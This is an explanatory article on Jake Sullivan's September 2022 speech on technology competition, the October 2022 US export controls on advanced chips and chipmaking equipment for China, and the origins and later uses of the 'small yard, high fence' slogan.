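# Jake Sullivan's September 2022 technology speech and the "small yard, high fence" doctrine

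## What did Sullivan say on 16 September 2022?

On 16 September 2022 Jake Sullivan, National Security Advisor to President Joe Biden, announced a change in the aim of American export controls. He told a technology summit that the United States had previously thought it enough to "stay only a couple of generations ahead" of its competitors in key technologies. In some of them, such as advanced logic and memory chips, it now had to "maintain as large of a lead as possible". Three weeks later the Commerce Department restricted China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools, and on 12 October Sullivan described the policy as a "small yard, high fence", meaning that the government would control few technologies but restrict them tightly. The slogan is about how many technologies to control, a separate question from how far ahead to stay, which the September speech addressed.

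### Background

The National Security Advisor works in the White House, advises the president on foreign and defence policy, and coordinates the departments that carry it out. The advisor cannot write regulations, so the speech by itself did not change any company's legal position.

An export control is a legally binding rule that requires companies to get a government licence before exporting certain goods, software or know-how to certain countries or companies, or for certain uses. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the controls on goods with both civilian and military uses. A licence requirement doesn't always stop trade. Before the speech, the government required licences to export specific semiconductor technologies to any Chinese buyer but approved most applications, according to CSET's *U.S. Semiconductor Exports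 to China*, a Georgetown University study.

According to the Stanford Emerging Technology Review (2026), logic chips, or processors, compute with data, while memory chips store information for the processors to use. AI depends heavily on both, because training a large model means repeating simple arithmetic an enormous number of times on numbers that move constantly between memory and processor. Better chips therefore let a developer train a larger model with the same time and electricity. Chipmakers label each generation of their manufacturing technology in nanometres (14 nm, 7 nm, 5 nm), and a smaller number means a more advanced chip. The number once referred to the size of a chip's smallest parts, but the Hoover Institution treats these labels as general names for successive generations.

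The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a private non-profit group led by Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, hosted Sullivan's speech. SCSP carried on the work of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), a temporary body that Congress created in 2018 and Schmidt chaired. Sullivan had addressed the commission in July 2021. According to the White House transcript of that earlier speech, he described three waves: an early internet that seemed to favour democracy, an authoritarian counter-revolution, and a third wave that democracies still had to bring about. He also said that the United States had lost the ability to manufacture leading-edge chips. He spoke only briefly about export controls, saying that the United States had to work with its partners to prepare these controls for "intense technology competition" and that some quieter initiatives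 on them would speed up in the coming months.

### The speech in order

The prepared text of the September 2022 speech, which the White House published, runs to about two thousand words. Sullivan named four pillars of technology strategy: investment in science and technology, talent, protection of technological advantages, and alliances. Before discussing each one, he explained why the government should favour some technologies over others. He borrowed the Pareto principle, a rule of thumb that a small share of causes produces most of the effects, and supposed that eighty percent of American success would depend on twenty percent of the technologies. He gave no calculation for the ratio, and used it as a reason for setting priorities rather than as an estimate.

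Three families of technology made his list:

- computing, which for him took in microelectronics, quantum information systems and AI;
- biotechnology and biomanufacturing;
- clean energy.

Sullivan called these families of technologies "force multipliers" because progress in each speeds up work elsewhere. The case was clearest for computing, which contributes to new discoveries in almost every science and to military modernisation. SCSP's *The Technologies That Will Drive Future American Competitiveness*, a chapter of the report on which Sullivan congratulated his hosts that day, lists five technologies: AI, computing power, networks, biotechnology, and energy generation and storage. Sullivan's families cover all of these except networks, though he mentioned 5G later in the speech when he discussed alliances.

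Much of the speech was about money and people. Sullivan pointed to the $52 billion for chip manufacturing and research in the CHIPS and Science Act, which Biden had signed in August, an executive order on biotechnology, and the climate spending in the Inflation Reduction Act. Public money was meant to attract private capital, not replace it. On talent, he wanted the United States to remain the first choice of the world's scientists and engineers, and described new guidance that let some highly qualified foreigners apply for a visa without an American employer's sponsorship. The alliances pillar mostly listed forums and agreements, including the US-EU Trade and Technology Council and AUKUS, the security partnership with Australia and Britain.

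Sullivan treated export controls as a form of protection, alongside the screening of foreign investment, cybersecurity and patents. He gave them eight sentences, less than a tenth of the text. He began with investment, as did Tarun Chhabra, one of his staff, when he summed up the speech at Brookings (2022) two weeks later. But the eight sentences on export controls contained a change of policy, while most of the rest of the speech restated laws and initiatives that the administration had already announced.

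### From a couple of generations to "as large as possible"

Sullivan began with what he called the "longstanding premise" of keeping "relative" advantages over competitors. By "relative" he meant a lead of a set size, which is enough once a country has it. He contrasted this with a lead that is never large enough.

Sullivan called the older approach a "sliding scale". As American technology advanced, the limit on what a rival could buy also rose but stayed behind it. *Assessing the New Semiconductor Export Controls*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, similarly describes the old approach as letting adversaries move up the technological frontier "at a deliberate lag".

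It is less clear how far this was ever a written policy. Reuters reported in March 2021 (carried by The Financial Express as *US panel recommends export 'choke points' to prevent Chinese dominance in semiconductors*) that the AI commission wanted to formalise a "longstanding regulatory practice" of holding China's chip industry two generations back, which implies that the practice was still only a habit of officials. Kevin Wolf, a former BIS official, described the system differently to Schneider and Zhang (2022), in *New Chip Export Controls and the Sullivan Tech Doctrine with Kevin Wolf*. He said that after the Cold War the controls covered items with an identifiable link to weapons and were deliberately not aimed at particular countries. CNAS's *The Illusion of Controls* (2023) is consistent with both accounts. It says Washington refused exports for military use, and also exports that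 would impair its ability to keep an advantage in commercial technology with possible military applications. "Sliding scale" is probably Sullivan's label for how that second test worked in practice for chips.

Sullivan then said that the strategic environment had changed, but he did not explain how at that point. Near the end of the speech he spoke of a competitor ready to spend "nearly limitless resources" on overtaking the United States. Wolf filled in the reasoning, arguing that China was acquiring commercial technology to modernise its military, so a rule covering only weapons parts would miss much of what mattered.

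Sullivan's argument depends mainly on the word "foundational". If many other fields depend on advanced chips, a country that falls behind in chips also falls behind in those fields, including weapons design. Settling for a small lead in such a technology therefore gives up more than settling for a small lead in an ordinary product. Sullivan applied this reasoning to "certain technologies" and gave only chips as an example. He did not say that the United States should seek the largest possible lead in all of biotechnology or clean energy.

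In a hypothetical example, the leading country starts at chip generation 10 and gains one generation every two years, but its rival may only buy chips up to generation 8. A sliding scale would raise that limit as the leader advances, while a fixed ceiling would keep it at generation 8.

| Years from start | Leader's generation | Sliding-scale limit | Gap | Fixed ceiling | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
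| 0 | 10 | 8 | 2 | 8 | 2 |
| 2 | 11 | 9 | 2 | 8 | 3 |
| 4 | 12 | 10 | 2 | 8 | 4 |
| 10 | 15 | 13 | 2 | 8 | 7 |

Under the sliding scale, the rival advances as fast as the leader and stays two generations behind. Under the ceiling, the gap after *t* years is 2 + *t*/2 generations. If each generation also doubled computing power, the sliding scale would keep the leader's advantage at fourfold, while the ceiling would widen it to 128-fold (2⁷) after ten years, when the gap reaches seven generations.

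SCSP's *National Action Plan for U.S. Advantage in Advanced Compute and Microelectronics* (2023) warned that Moore's Law, the prediction that computing power would double every two years, was breaking down. If the leader's chips improve more slowly, its lead grows more slowly too. Also, the ceiling only limits what the rival can buy, not what it can learn to make, and a country that cannot buy generation 9 has a strong reason to build it.

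Sullivan did not mention a fixed ceiling, and he gave no number of generations, threshold in nanometres or date. His phrase "as large of a lead as possible" is compatible with a fixed ceiling, with one that comes down over time, or with leaving the controls unchanged and spending more at home. He did not name China in the passage on export controls. The speech mentions China twice, once for the number of scientists and engineers it trains and once because companies that take CHIPS Act money face limits on investing there. The phrase "small yard, high fence" does not appear in the text.

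### The Russia precedent

The second half of the export-control passage has received less attention. The United States and its allies had restricted technology exports to Russia after it invaded Ukraine in February 2022. Sullivan said the resulting shortage had forced the Russians to put chips from dishwashers into military equipment. He concluded that export controls could be more than a "preventative tool" and could serve as a "new strategic asset" to penalize adversaries and, over time, even weaken them on the battlefield.

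This is a different purpose from keeping a lead. A preventive control succeeds if the sensitive item never arrives, but a control meant to leave an adversary worse off can also work on items that aren't advanced, such as dishwasher chips. The Russian example therefore supports broad controls on ordinary goods at least as well as it supports tight controls on a few sophisticated ones. Sullivan said that controls of this kind had to be "comprehensive", which fits awkwardly with the 80/20 reasoning from earlier in the speech.

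The evidence also covered only the first months of the controls. The U.S. Department of Commerce reported that Russia's semiconductor imports had fallen by nearly 70 percent from a year earlier, and that production of hypersonic ballistic missiles had nearly ceased. The department said it relied on public reporting. A comparison with the previous year also cannot separate the effect of the controls from the effects of the war or of foreign companies choosing to leave Russia. The figures make it plausible that the controls hurt Russia in those first months, but they could not show that the damage would last, or that the same method would work on China, which has a far larger electronics industry.

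### The commission's two generations

Sullivan was also rejecting a target recommended by NSCAI, the predecessor of his hosts, SCSP. NSCAI's *The Final Report*, from March 2021, urged the United States to stay "at least two generations ahead of potential adversaries" in microelectronics. The detailed plans in NSCAI's *Blueprint for Action* repeat the goal and name China. SCSP is a separate organisation but has the same chairman, so the audience will have recognised Sullivan's reference to a "couple of generations".

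The departure is smaller than it first looks, partly because "at least" sets only a minimum. The commission also argued in NSCAI's *Technology Protection* that export controls should slow competitors' efforts to build their own industries, which goes further than keeping a fixed lead. It wanted the United States, the Netherlands and Japan to refuse almost all licences for selling China the lithography machines, which print circuit patterns on silicon with light, that could make chips at 16 nm and below. Factories in Taiwan and South Korea were then producing 5 nm chips, with the 10 nm and 7 nm generations in between, so a ban that worked would have held China back by more than two generations.

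The commission was more careful in its choice of targets than Sullivan, who did not distinguish between chokepoints and general-use chips. It favoured targeting chokepoints, meaning products that a supply chain cannot do without and that only a few suppliers make, and warned that sweeping controls on general-use chips could do substantial damage to American industry.

In 2021 remarks reproduced by the consulting firm WestExec, Robert Work, the commission's vice chair, said that the United States was two generations ahead of China in hardware but "110 miles away" from being perhaps two behind. He was referring to Taiwan, where so much of that hardware came from. Even strict export controls do not reduce this dependence on Taiwan, but the factory subsidies in Sullivan's first pillar were at least aimed at it.

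### First reactions

William Reinsch, a trade specialist at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, responded within days in CSIS's *Schrödinger's Cat Emerges from the Bag*. He called the protection pillar "the most explicit statement so far" of a shift he had predicted weeks earlier, and he read the Russia passage as the template for that shift. His main complaint was that Sullivan had not acknowledged that the policy might cost American technology companies export revenue. The companies rely on that revenue, and the country was counting on them for its future innovations. Reinsch also doubted that allies who had united over Russia in a crisis would accept a long campaign against China.

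He also thought Sullivan was abandoning an established American policy of "higher fences around a smaller number of items", though Sullivan described his own policy in nearly those words less than a month later.

Analysts at the research firm Rhodium Group interpreted the speech's breadth differently. In *Running Target*, published before the October rule, they saw the list of priority technologies getting shorter while the limit on each became stricter. From Sullivan's words and press reports of coming restrictions, they inferred a fixed threshold at 14 nm, a level that SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, could already produce. Controls agreed with other countries at the time were aimed at 5 nm and below. The analysts thought the White House wanted to freeze China at its current level and no longer let the limit move with innovation. This corresponds to the fixed ceiling in the table above.

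Reinsch and Rhodium Group were partly talking about different things. The 80/20 passage does support a short list of technologies, but controls on a short list can still affect a great deal of trade. Rhodium Group explained that much of the equipment for making chips below 14 nm also makes older ones, so a blunt threshold would affect much more than leading-edge chips. Its analysts added that the approach rested on untested assumptions: that China would absorb the damage without innovating its way around the controls, that allies would follow, that foreign companies would keep using American components despite now having a reason to design them out, and that a more hawkish administration would not broaden the new powers.

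## How did the speech relate to the October 2022 chip rule?

In the speech, Sullivan gave a public reason for a policy the government had already begun to apply. On 26 August 2022, three weeks earlier, officials told Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, that it now needed a licence to export its A100 chip and the forthcoming H100 to China or Russia. Nvidia disclosed this on 31 August in a regulatory filing, which Shacknews quotes in *NVIDIA (NVDA) exports to China have new U.S. government-imposed license requirements*. Its rival AMD confirmed the same day that it could no longer ship its MI250 chip to China, though it believed its MI100 was unaffected, according to Reuters' *AMD says U.S. told it to stop shipping top AI chip* (2022). Many accounts date the restrictions to 1 September, when the news spread. That day, McGregor (2022) reported in *U.S. ban on Nvidia and AMD A.I. chip sales*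 that Nvidia could lose up to $400 million in sales.

The Commerce Department imposed these restrictions through what export lawyers call an "is informed" letter, which BIS can use to tell a company that certain exports need a licence without first publishing a rule. According to Converge Digest's *U.S. blocks shipments of NVIDIA's A100 and H100 to China, Russia* (2022), Nvidia's letter covered not only those two chips but also any future Nvidia chip that roughly matched the A100 in both peak performance and the speed of its connections to other chips. The October rule used the same two measurements.

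Sullivan spoke on 16 September. At a public event on 30 September, the moderator asked Tarun Chhabra, the senior director for technology on Sullivan's National Security Council staff, whether the Nvidia restriction was a one-off. According to the transcript, Brookings' *Global China* (2022), Chhabra answered that letters like the one restricting Nvidia "tend to be followed by" a public rule and that the government would say more "relatively soon". BIS released the rule on 7 October.

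### Did the speech shape the rule?

These dates make it very unlikely that the speech caused the rule. Alan Estevez, the under secretary of commerce who ran BIS, said on 27 October in CNAS's *A Conversation with Under Secretary of Commerce Alan F. Estevez* (2022) that the rule was part of a review of China policy he had announced to Congress in July, and that his staff had been "working on this for a while". Asked why it had come out in October, he replied that the timing "just worked out" and that the rule was ready. Three weeks would also have been very little time to write a rule of more than a hundred pages and get it cleared by other departments. Kevin Wolf, the former BIS official, told Schneider and Zhang that BIS publishes nothing until at least the Defense, State and Energy Departments have also cleared it.

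The rule's preamble does not mention the speech. *US Imposes Additional Export Controls Restrictions on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing* (2022), by the law firm Covington, described Sullivan's remarks as having "previewed" the new approach. The evidence supports that description better than the claim that the speech shaped the rule.

That conclusion is about the speech, but Sullivan himself may have influenced the rule long before he gave it. Wolf said that the rule carried out "the instructions given to them by the National Security Advisor". He had left government by then and was discussing the speech, so his remark is weak evidence of a private order. Estevez gave a more direct account at CNAS, where he said that BIS had "guidance from the top" to protect technology and that Sullivan was among the officials calling allies about matching controls. After leaving office,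 Sullivan said in ChinaTalk's *Jake Sullivan* that he had created the technology directorate at the National Security Council and had treated semiconductor export controls as an issue he had to follow closely. He also said that, before imposing the controls, his team had considered how China might retaliate.

Sullivan therefore set the direction and followed the work, while BIS wrote the rule under Estevez and Thea Kendler, the assistant secretary for export administration. Chhabra spent much of his time consulting allies. None of these accounts identifies who chose the thresholds.

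### What the rule restricted

The rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), took effect in stages. According to a BIS press release, the equipment controls began on 7 October and the limits on what Americans could do began on 12 October. The chip and supercomputer controls followed on 21 October. BIS adopted a "presumption of denial" for most applications, meaning that officials expect to refuse the licence. It predicted about 1,700 extra applications a year, nearly all for chips and the computers containing them.

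Exporters need a licence to send China any chip that exceeds set thresholds for both calculation speed and the speed of data exchange with other chips, or any computer containing such a chip. The thresholds are absolute numbers, so they work like the fixed ceiling in the earlier example. Paul Scharre of CNAS asked Estevez whether the limit would move as a "sliding scale" or stay where it was. Estevez said he expected "to be standing on that floor". His answer is the clearest sign that officials applied Sullivan's rejection of the sliding scale to chips, but it was only an expectation, and BIS could still change the numbers.

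**Supercomputers.** BIS defined a supercomputer as a system that can perform at least 100 petaflops at 64-bit precision, or 200 at 32-bit, within 41,600 cubic feet (about 1,180 cubic metres). A petaflop is a thousand trillion calculations a second. Exporters need a licence for many chips and other items if they know the items will go into such a machine in China, even when the chips fall below the chip threshold. Kendler (2022), in *Written Presentation of Assistant Secretary Thea D. Rozman Kendler*, called these machines "exascale", but an exascale computer performs 1,000 petaflops, ten times the 64-bit threshold. The supercomputer limit also fits the aim of the largest possible lead, because it is fixed and applies to the whole machine, which makes it harder to reach the same power by combining many weaker chips.

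**Chipmaking equipment.** BIS added a list of deposition machines, which lay extremely thin films of metals such as cobalt and tungsten on a silicon wafer. Estevez said that only American companies made these "11 or so tools". Chhabra had explained the reasoning at Brookings: a control makes little sense if the other country can copy the technology overnight or if a foreign firm simply takes over the sale. BIS also required a licence for any item under its jurisdiction, however ordinary, if the exporter knew that it would help make chips at a Chinese factory producing any of the following:

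- logic chips at 16/14 nm or below, or with non-planar transistors, which rise above the silicon surface instead of lying flat;
- DRAM, the working memory that processors use, at 18 nm half-pitch or below (half the distance between repeated features on the chip);
- NAND, the flash memory that keeps data when the power is off, with 128 layers or more.

A further restriction covered parts for Chinese companies that wanted to build chipmaking machines of their own.

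The factory limits did more than preserve a lead. SMIC had reached mass production at 14 nm that same year, eight years after Intel, according to CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*. BIS was therefore restricting supplies to an existing factory, at the level Rhodium Group had inferred before the rule was published. These limits were also fixed numbers. But BIS considered applications from American and allied companies' factories in China case by case, and Estevez said that China could keep making chips at 28 nm and above. For advanced chips, the rule came close to Sullivan's "as large of a lead as possible", but it left most of the trade in older chips unrestricted.

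American law does not ordinarily cover a chip that a Taiwanese factory makes and sells to China, but the foreign direct product rule extends it to goods made abroad with American technology, software or equipment. BIS created two new versions of the rule, one for advanced chips and one for supercomputers, and expanded an existing one for 28 Chinese organisations. The organisations included the National University of Defense Technology, several supercomputing centres, and AI companies such as SenseTime and iFlytek.

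Speaking at CNAS, Estevez described how this works. A Chinese company designs an AI chip and asks TSMC, the Taiwanese contract manufacturer, to make it. TSMC relies on American technology, so if the finished chip meets the threshold, TSMC cannot send it to China without an American licence. The two new versions use the same fixed thresholds as the chip and supercomputer controls. Without the new versions, foreign manufacturers could have supplied much of what American companies could no longer sell, and the controls would have cost American firms revenue without adding much to America's lead.

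**US persons.** The last part of the rule restricts people as well as goods. American citizens, permanent residents, companies organised under American law and anyone located in the United States need a licence to ship or service even wholly foreign equipment for Chinese factories above the limits. This matters because, as CSIS pointed out, chipmaking machines need constant attention from their suppliers. BIS relied on its power to stop Americans from supporting weapons of mass destruction. It argued that China's policy of "military-civil fusion", which removes barriers between civilian and military research, made the final use of a chip hard to trace. Estevez said he was not trying to catch "the billing clerk", and BIS guidance later exempted clerical work. The factory limits that trigger this part are fixed, and it protects the US lead by withholding know-how, which border controls cannot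 stop.

### A worked example: the A100 and its slower-linked versions

The test for chips had two conditions. The first was a processing score of at least 4,800, which BIS calculated by multiplying a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. A chip that performs 600 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers scores 4,800, and so does one that performs 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers. The second condition was that the chip could exchange at least 600 gigabytes a second with other chips, not counting its working memory.

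Nvidia rates the A100 at 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second. Multiplying 312 by the bit length of 16 gives 4,992, which is 4 percent above the processing threshold. The chip's links run at 600 gigabytes a second, exactly the other threshold, so it met both conditions.

As CSIS explained, BIS included the second condition, on the speed of links between chips, to try to restrict data-centre chips while leaving gaming chips on sale. Developers train large AI models on many chips working together, while a chip in a games console works mostly alone. But the control covered only chips that met both conditions, so a designer could avoid it by falling short on one. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800 and later the H800, versions of the A100 and H100 with slower links.

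| Chip | Processing score (approx.) | Link speed, GB/s | Met the October 2022 test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,990 | 600 | Yes |
| A800 | 4,990 | 400 | No |
| H100 | 15,800 | 900 | Yes |
| H800 | 15,800 | 400 | No |

Slower links delay the exchange of data between chips without slowing the calculations inside each one. Nvidia could therefore legally sell China the H800, which had about three times the processing score of the A100 that BIS had barred. Although the threshold stayed fixed, the best chip legally on sale in China still improved, which is what Sullivan had said he wanted to end.

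BIS dropped the link-speed condition in a rule it announced on 17 October 2023. A processing score of 4,800 was now enough by itself to require a licence, so the rule covered both the A800 and the H800. BIS also added a measure of performance relative to chip area to cover some less powerful chips.

Sullivan later conceded the mistake. He told ChinaTalk that the government had to update the controls partly because "that interconnect speed criteria didn't make sense", and added that "we were learning as we went". He said the H100 had slipped through, but the August letter to Nvidia already covered that chip, so he probably meant the H800. That letter, which predated his speech, contained the mistake, and Chhabra described the same pair of conditions at Brookings without any sign of doubt.

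### How officials used the speech

Commerce officials connected the rule to the speech. On a public call to brief companies on 13 October, Kendler repeated Sullivan's language about "relative" advantages and "as large of a lead as possible" almost word for word, and said that this was what the new measures "seek to accomplish". She also said that BIS had drawn the measures narrowly to limit their effect on commerce. When an advisory committee asked on 2 November whether more controls on China were coming, Kendler had nothing to announce but referred the members to Sullivan's speech.

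Estevez described the goal more loosely. He told the CNAS audience that the United States was no longer trying to stay two generations ahead and was "now just trying to keep ahead". Taken literally, that is a more modest goal than Sullivan's, since a one-generation lead would satisfy it. But he was speaking off the cuff, and his answer about the floor is better evidence of what he intended. He also called the rule "business as usual" for BIS. Kendler called it "just another step", but that is hard to reconcile with her statement that the situation required a new approach.

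The speech and the rule also justify the controls differently. The rule's preamble cites specific dangers: nuclear weapons design, faster military decisions, electronic warfare and the surveillance of Chinese citizens. It does not mention maximising a lead. Those dangers justify a control only where advanced chips contribute to them, whereas Sullivan's aim of "as large of a lead as possible" has no obvious limit. Kendler connected the two justifications through AI, arguing that it depends on advanced chips and is useful in almost any field, civilian or military. CSET's *Worth Knowing* also connected them, citing Sullivan to explain the new aim and military-civil fusion to explain why the earlier controls had failed.

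An audience member at CNAS, Jon Bateman of the Carnegie Endowment, pressed Estevez on whether the damage to China's economy might exceed the damage to its military. Estevez said that BIS could consider this but that national security would outweigh it. He denied that the aim was China's "economic destruction".

### Wolf's and CSIS's readings

Wolf saw the speech as a change of philosophy and called it "a transformational document" in his interview with Schneider and Zhang. In 2018 Congress had told the government to identify "emerging and foundational technologies" that needed control, but had not defined national security beyond its traditional link to weapons. In his view, neither the Trump nor the Biden administration had provided a broader definition until Sullivan spoke. The rule then applied the new idea to inputs several steps removed from weapons. Modern weapons need advanced computing,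 which needs advanced chips, and those chips need special machines and people to service them. Wolf acknowledged that most uses of the controlled items were commercial.

Sullivan's word "foundational" also appears in the 2018 law, but BIS did not issue the rule under the provision that uses it. BIS would then have had to publish a proposal and invite comments first, and it said the need was too urgent. Wolf suspected that officials also feared advance notice would let companies stockpile. He called the rule "really thoughtful," which is more notable because he represented many of the affected firms as a lawyer, though he also had reason to stay on good terms with BIS.

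In its analysis of the rule, CSIS described four connected chokeholds: on AI chips, the software for designing them, the machines for making them, and the parts for those machines. CSIS argued that the August letters would have been self-defeating on their own, since Chinese chip designers would have gained the customers that Nvidia lost. The October rule made it much harder for those designers to get competing chips made, at home or abroad. This is another reason to think that officials planned the letters and the rule together, although CSIS inferred the plan from how the measures fit together.

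CSIS also explained why the controls covered all of China and not only its military. In 2015 the Obama administration stopped Intel from selling its best processors to the National University of Defense Technology, but the university kept buying them through shell companies and using them to build leading supercomputers.

CSIS concluded that Washington had moved from staying two generations ahead of China to pushing China below its current level, which CSIS called "strangling with an intent to kill". Wolf saw a tailored measure and "not a broad decoupling agenda". The two readings are compatible if Wolf meant trade as a whole and CSIS meant the most advanced producers. The legal text supports CSIS's reading for SMIC's 14 nm factory, because BIS restricted even ordinary American supplies to that factory.

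## What does "small yard, high fence" mean, and where does it come from?

The "small yard" is the few technologies that a government controls, and the "high fence" is the tight controls on them. American officials used versions of this image for more than thirty years before Sullivan did, mostly to argue for fewer controls.

### The case for a shorter list

In May 1990, as Soviet power in Eastern Europe was collapsing, President George H. W. Bush proposed shortening the list of goods that the United States and its allies jointly refused to sell to the Soviet bloc. The allies maintained this list through a committee called COCOM. *Statement by Press Secretary Fitzwater on Modifications of Export Controls* (Fitzwater, 1990) described the proposal as "higher fences around fewer goods". Bush wanted to drop 30 of the 120 industrial categories and substantially reduce another 13, partly because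 buyers could get items such as personal computers almost anywhere, so a Western refusal achieved little.

Robert Gates, President Obama's defence secretary, made a similar case twenty years later. In *Remarks by Secretary Gates to the Business Executives for National Security* (2010), he called for "higher walls" around "fewer, more critical items", because officials could enforce a shorter list more strictly. When he tracked prohibited technology transfers for the CIA in the 1980s, the list of controlled technologies was too long for the agency to monitor, and his staff wasted time on technologies "you could buy at Radio Shack", an electronics chain. In 2010 the government was still approving well over 95 percent of applications to export to European Union and NATO countries, and it required separate licences for small parts of F-16 fighters it had already agreed to sell.

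The yard appears in the Obama White House's *Fact Sheet on the President's Export Control Reform Initiative*, published the same day, 20 April 2010. It said the goal was "to build high walls around a smaller yard" by concentrating enforcement on the "crown jewels". The fact sheet put the phrase in quotation marks without naming a speaker, but a later Fox Business report, *Obama Fleshes Out Plan to Revamp Export Controls*, attributed nearly the same words to Gates. Abramson's *Gates Outlines Export Control Overhaul* gave "higher fences around fewer items" as a common description of the plan. That description almost exactly matches the established policy that William Reinsch accused Sullivan of abandoning in September 2022.

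### Did Gates use those words?

In October 2018, Lorand Laskai and Samm Sacks, then at the Council on Foreign Relations and the Center for Strategic and International Studies, credited Gates with the exact slogan. In their *Foreign Affairs* article, which Majalla reprinted as *The Right Way to Protect America's Innovation Advantage*, they urged policymakers to adopt what he had "once termed" a "small yard, high fence" approach, but did not say where he had used the term. Sacks credited him again in testimony to the House Foreign Affairs Committee in May 2019, but her footnote cites only the 2018 article.

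The phrase does not appear in Gates's 2010 speech or in his answers to questions afterwards, though he may have used it elsewhere. The documents support only the weaker claim that Gates promoted the idea in similar words and that Laskai and Sacks popularised the version Sullivan later adopted.

Gates wanted a small yard because a long list wasted officials' attention. Laskai and Sacks also argued that a long list could damage American innovation. The Trump administration was considering ways to separate the American and Chinese technology industries, including visa restrictions and wider export controls. Laskai and Sacks replied that American chipmakers earned substantial profits in China and spent much of the money on research, so a broad separation would weaken the companies that gave the United States its lead.

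In her testimony, Sacks proposed three tests for deciding which technologies needed greater control. A technology should be essential to the military, few experts outside the United States and like-minded countries should understand it, and no country without similar export controls should be developing it. She warned against treating a technology as "essential" merely because armed forces could use it, since they buy so many commercial products. Advanced AI chips have mostly commercial uses, so they would pass her second and third tests more easily than her first.

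### What changed in Sullivan's hands

Sullivan adopted the slogan on 12 October 2022, five days after BIS announced the chip rule, while presenting the administration's National Security Strategy at Georgetown University. According to the White House transcript (2022), he said people had cited the concept at think tanks, universities and conferences for years, and added, "We are now implementing it." He did not mention Gates.

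He also said that "chokepoints for foundational technologies" belonged in the yard. In September he had used the word "foundational" to justify seeking the largest possible lead. By adding chokepoints, which the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence had also favoured targeting, he suggested how the United States could pursue that lead without controlling all of computing.

Bush and Gates had used the image to argue for taking goods off a list. Sullivan used it to describe new restrictions and did not propose removing any old ones. This makes his claim of a small yard harder to check, because an official adding controls can't point to items that have come off the list, only to items the government could have restricted but did not.

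To keep the yard small over time, Gates also wanted a list with several tiers, so that an item could be "cascaded from a higher to a lower level of control" as it became less sensitive. Like the sliding scale that Sullivan rejected, this system would loosen restrictions on a technology as it aged.

In the earlier example of chip generations, generation 9 is six generations old after ten years under the fixed ceiling but is still restricted. Gates would probably have moved it to a lower tier. But if the rival still can't make generation 9 or buy it elsewhere, selling it would shrink the leader's advantage, so a government seeking the largest possible lead has a reason to keep the restriction. Once the rival can make generation 9 itself, the government can drop the control without losing any of its lead. Sullivan's aim therefore lets items leave the yard mainly after the controls on them have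 stopped working.

### How Sullivan defined the slogan later

Sullivan returned to the phrase in April 2023, when foreign governments were asking how far the new policy would go. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on Renewing American Economic Leadership* (2023), delivered at Brookings, he said that the controls covered "a narrow slice of technology" and a small number of countries. He denied China's charge that they amounted to a "technology blockade" and promised that export controls would "remain narrowly focused on technology that could tilt the military balance". This test is stricter than asking whether a technology is foundational, because a technology can matter to many industries without changing the military balance. To show that Washington was not cutting off trade, he cited record US-China trade the previous year. That figure shows that plenty of ordinary trade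 continued, but it does not measure how much advanced technology the controls covered.

He gave a more detailed method in October 2024. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan at the Brookings Institution* (2024), he listed four questions that officials asked before imposing a control:

- Which sensitive technologies are foundational to national security, or likely to become so?
- In which of them does the United States have a clear advantage that competitors will try hardest to close, and in which is it behind and open to coercion?
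- Can competitors quickly find a substitute, either at home or in a third country?
- How broad and durable a coalition could the United States build around the control?

The third and fourth questions can keep even an important technology out of the yard. The first could enlarge the yard, because it includes technologies that are not yet foundational. None of the four covers what a control would cost American companies, which had been Laskai and Sacks's main concern. In the discussion afterwards, transcribed by Brookings, Sullivan said that American officials worked through the same questions with allies. He also described the small yard as the third part of "de-risking", after investment at home and more varied supply chains.

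Sullivan told the same audience that the government was "not looking to expand it needlessly". That was weaker than his 2023 promise because it allowed any expansion that officials considered necessary. He also treated restrictions on Chinese technology in internet-connected cars as separate from export controls and investment screening. By his definition, a US ban on importing Chinese products would not enlarge the yard, though a Chinese manufacturer might well see it as part of the same policy.

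Sullivan (2026) gave his fullest definition after he left office, in *The Tech High Ground*, an essay in *Foreign Affairs*. He defined the small yard as being selective about what the United States controls, and the high fence as "tight restrictions" on those few technologies. This is close to what Laskai and Sacks had written in 2018. His three examples cover investment as well as goods: the chip controls, export controls on sophisticated biotechnology equipment, and limits on American investment in China's production of sensitive technologies such as quantum computing.

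In both 2024 and 2026 he said that the yard should contain the most sensitive technologies "that will define national security and strategic competition". Strategic competition is much broader than the military balance and could include technologies that matter mainly for economic power. In the essay, Sullivan also treated the lead as a means to other goals, writing that the United States would have failed if it pulled ahead of China on some measure without making Americans more secure or giving them greater opportunity. He still opposed any relaxation of the controls on advanced computing, though, because computing power supports a lead in AI and AI could speed up progress in nearly every other field.

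### Why keep the yard small?

Sullivan gave an interview to ChinaTalk, probably in the second half of 2025, since he discussed that year's tariffs and *Breakneck*, a book by Dan Wang that came out in August. The host, Jordan Schneider, asked why the administration had not taken the September speech to its extreme and cut China off from everything, and Sullivan gave three reasons.

He first argued that a complete cutoff would provoke dramatic retaliation, and he pointed to China's reaction when President Trump imposed tariffs of 145 percent. China's strongest weapon was its control of rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for powerful magnets. But tariffs are different from export controls, so this is only indirect evidence that a larger yard would have had the same result.

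Paul Triolo, a technology consultant and fellow at the Asia Society, disputes the idea that the small yard avoided retaliation. In *Rethinking the “Small Yard, High Fence” Framework*, he argued that years of American controls had pushed China to build its own licensing system, which it applied to seven rare earths on 4 April 2025. The licensing requirement began in the same month as the tariffs, which supports Sullivan's account of what triggered it. But Triolo dates China's preparations to 2022, so the chip controls may well have contributed.

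Sullivan's second reason was that officials needed to separate technologies with real security implications from those with broad commercial or consumer uses. Advanced chips are hard to place in either group, because the same chip can train a model for a weapons laboratory or for an online shop. The numerical limits in the October 2022 rule sort chips by how powerful they are, so they cannot distinguish military buyers from civilian ones.

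His third reason was political, since the administration had to win the support of allies, American companies and a government whose members held very different views. A friend in the technology industry had told him the yard should be big and include older chips too. Sullivan thought a smaller yard was easier to sustain over the long term, but acknowledged that it was "hard to say for sure".

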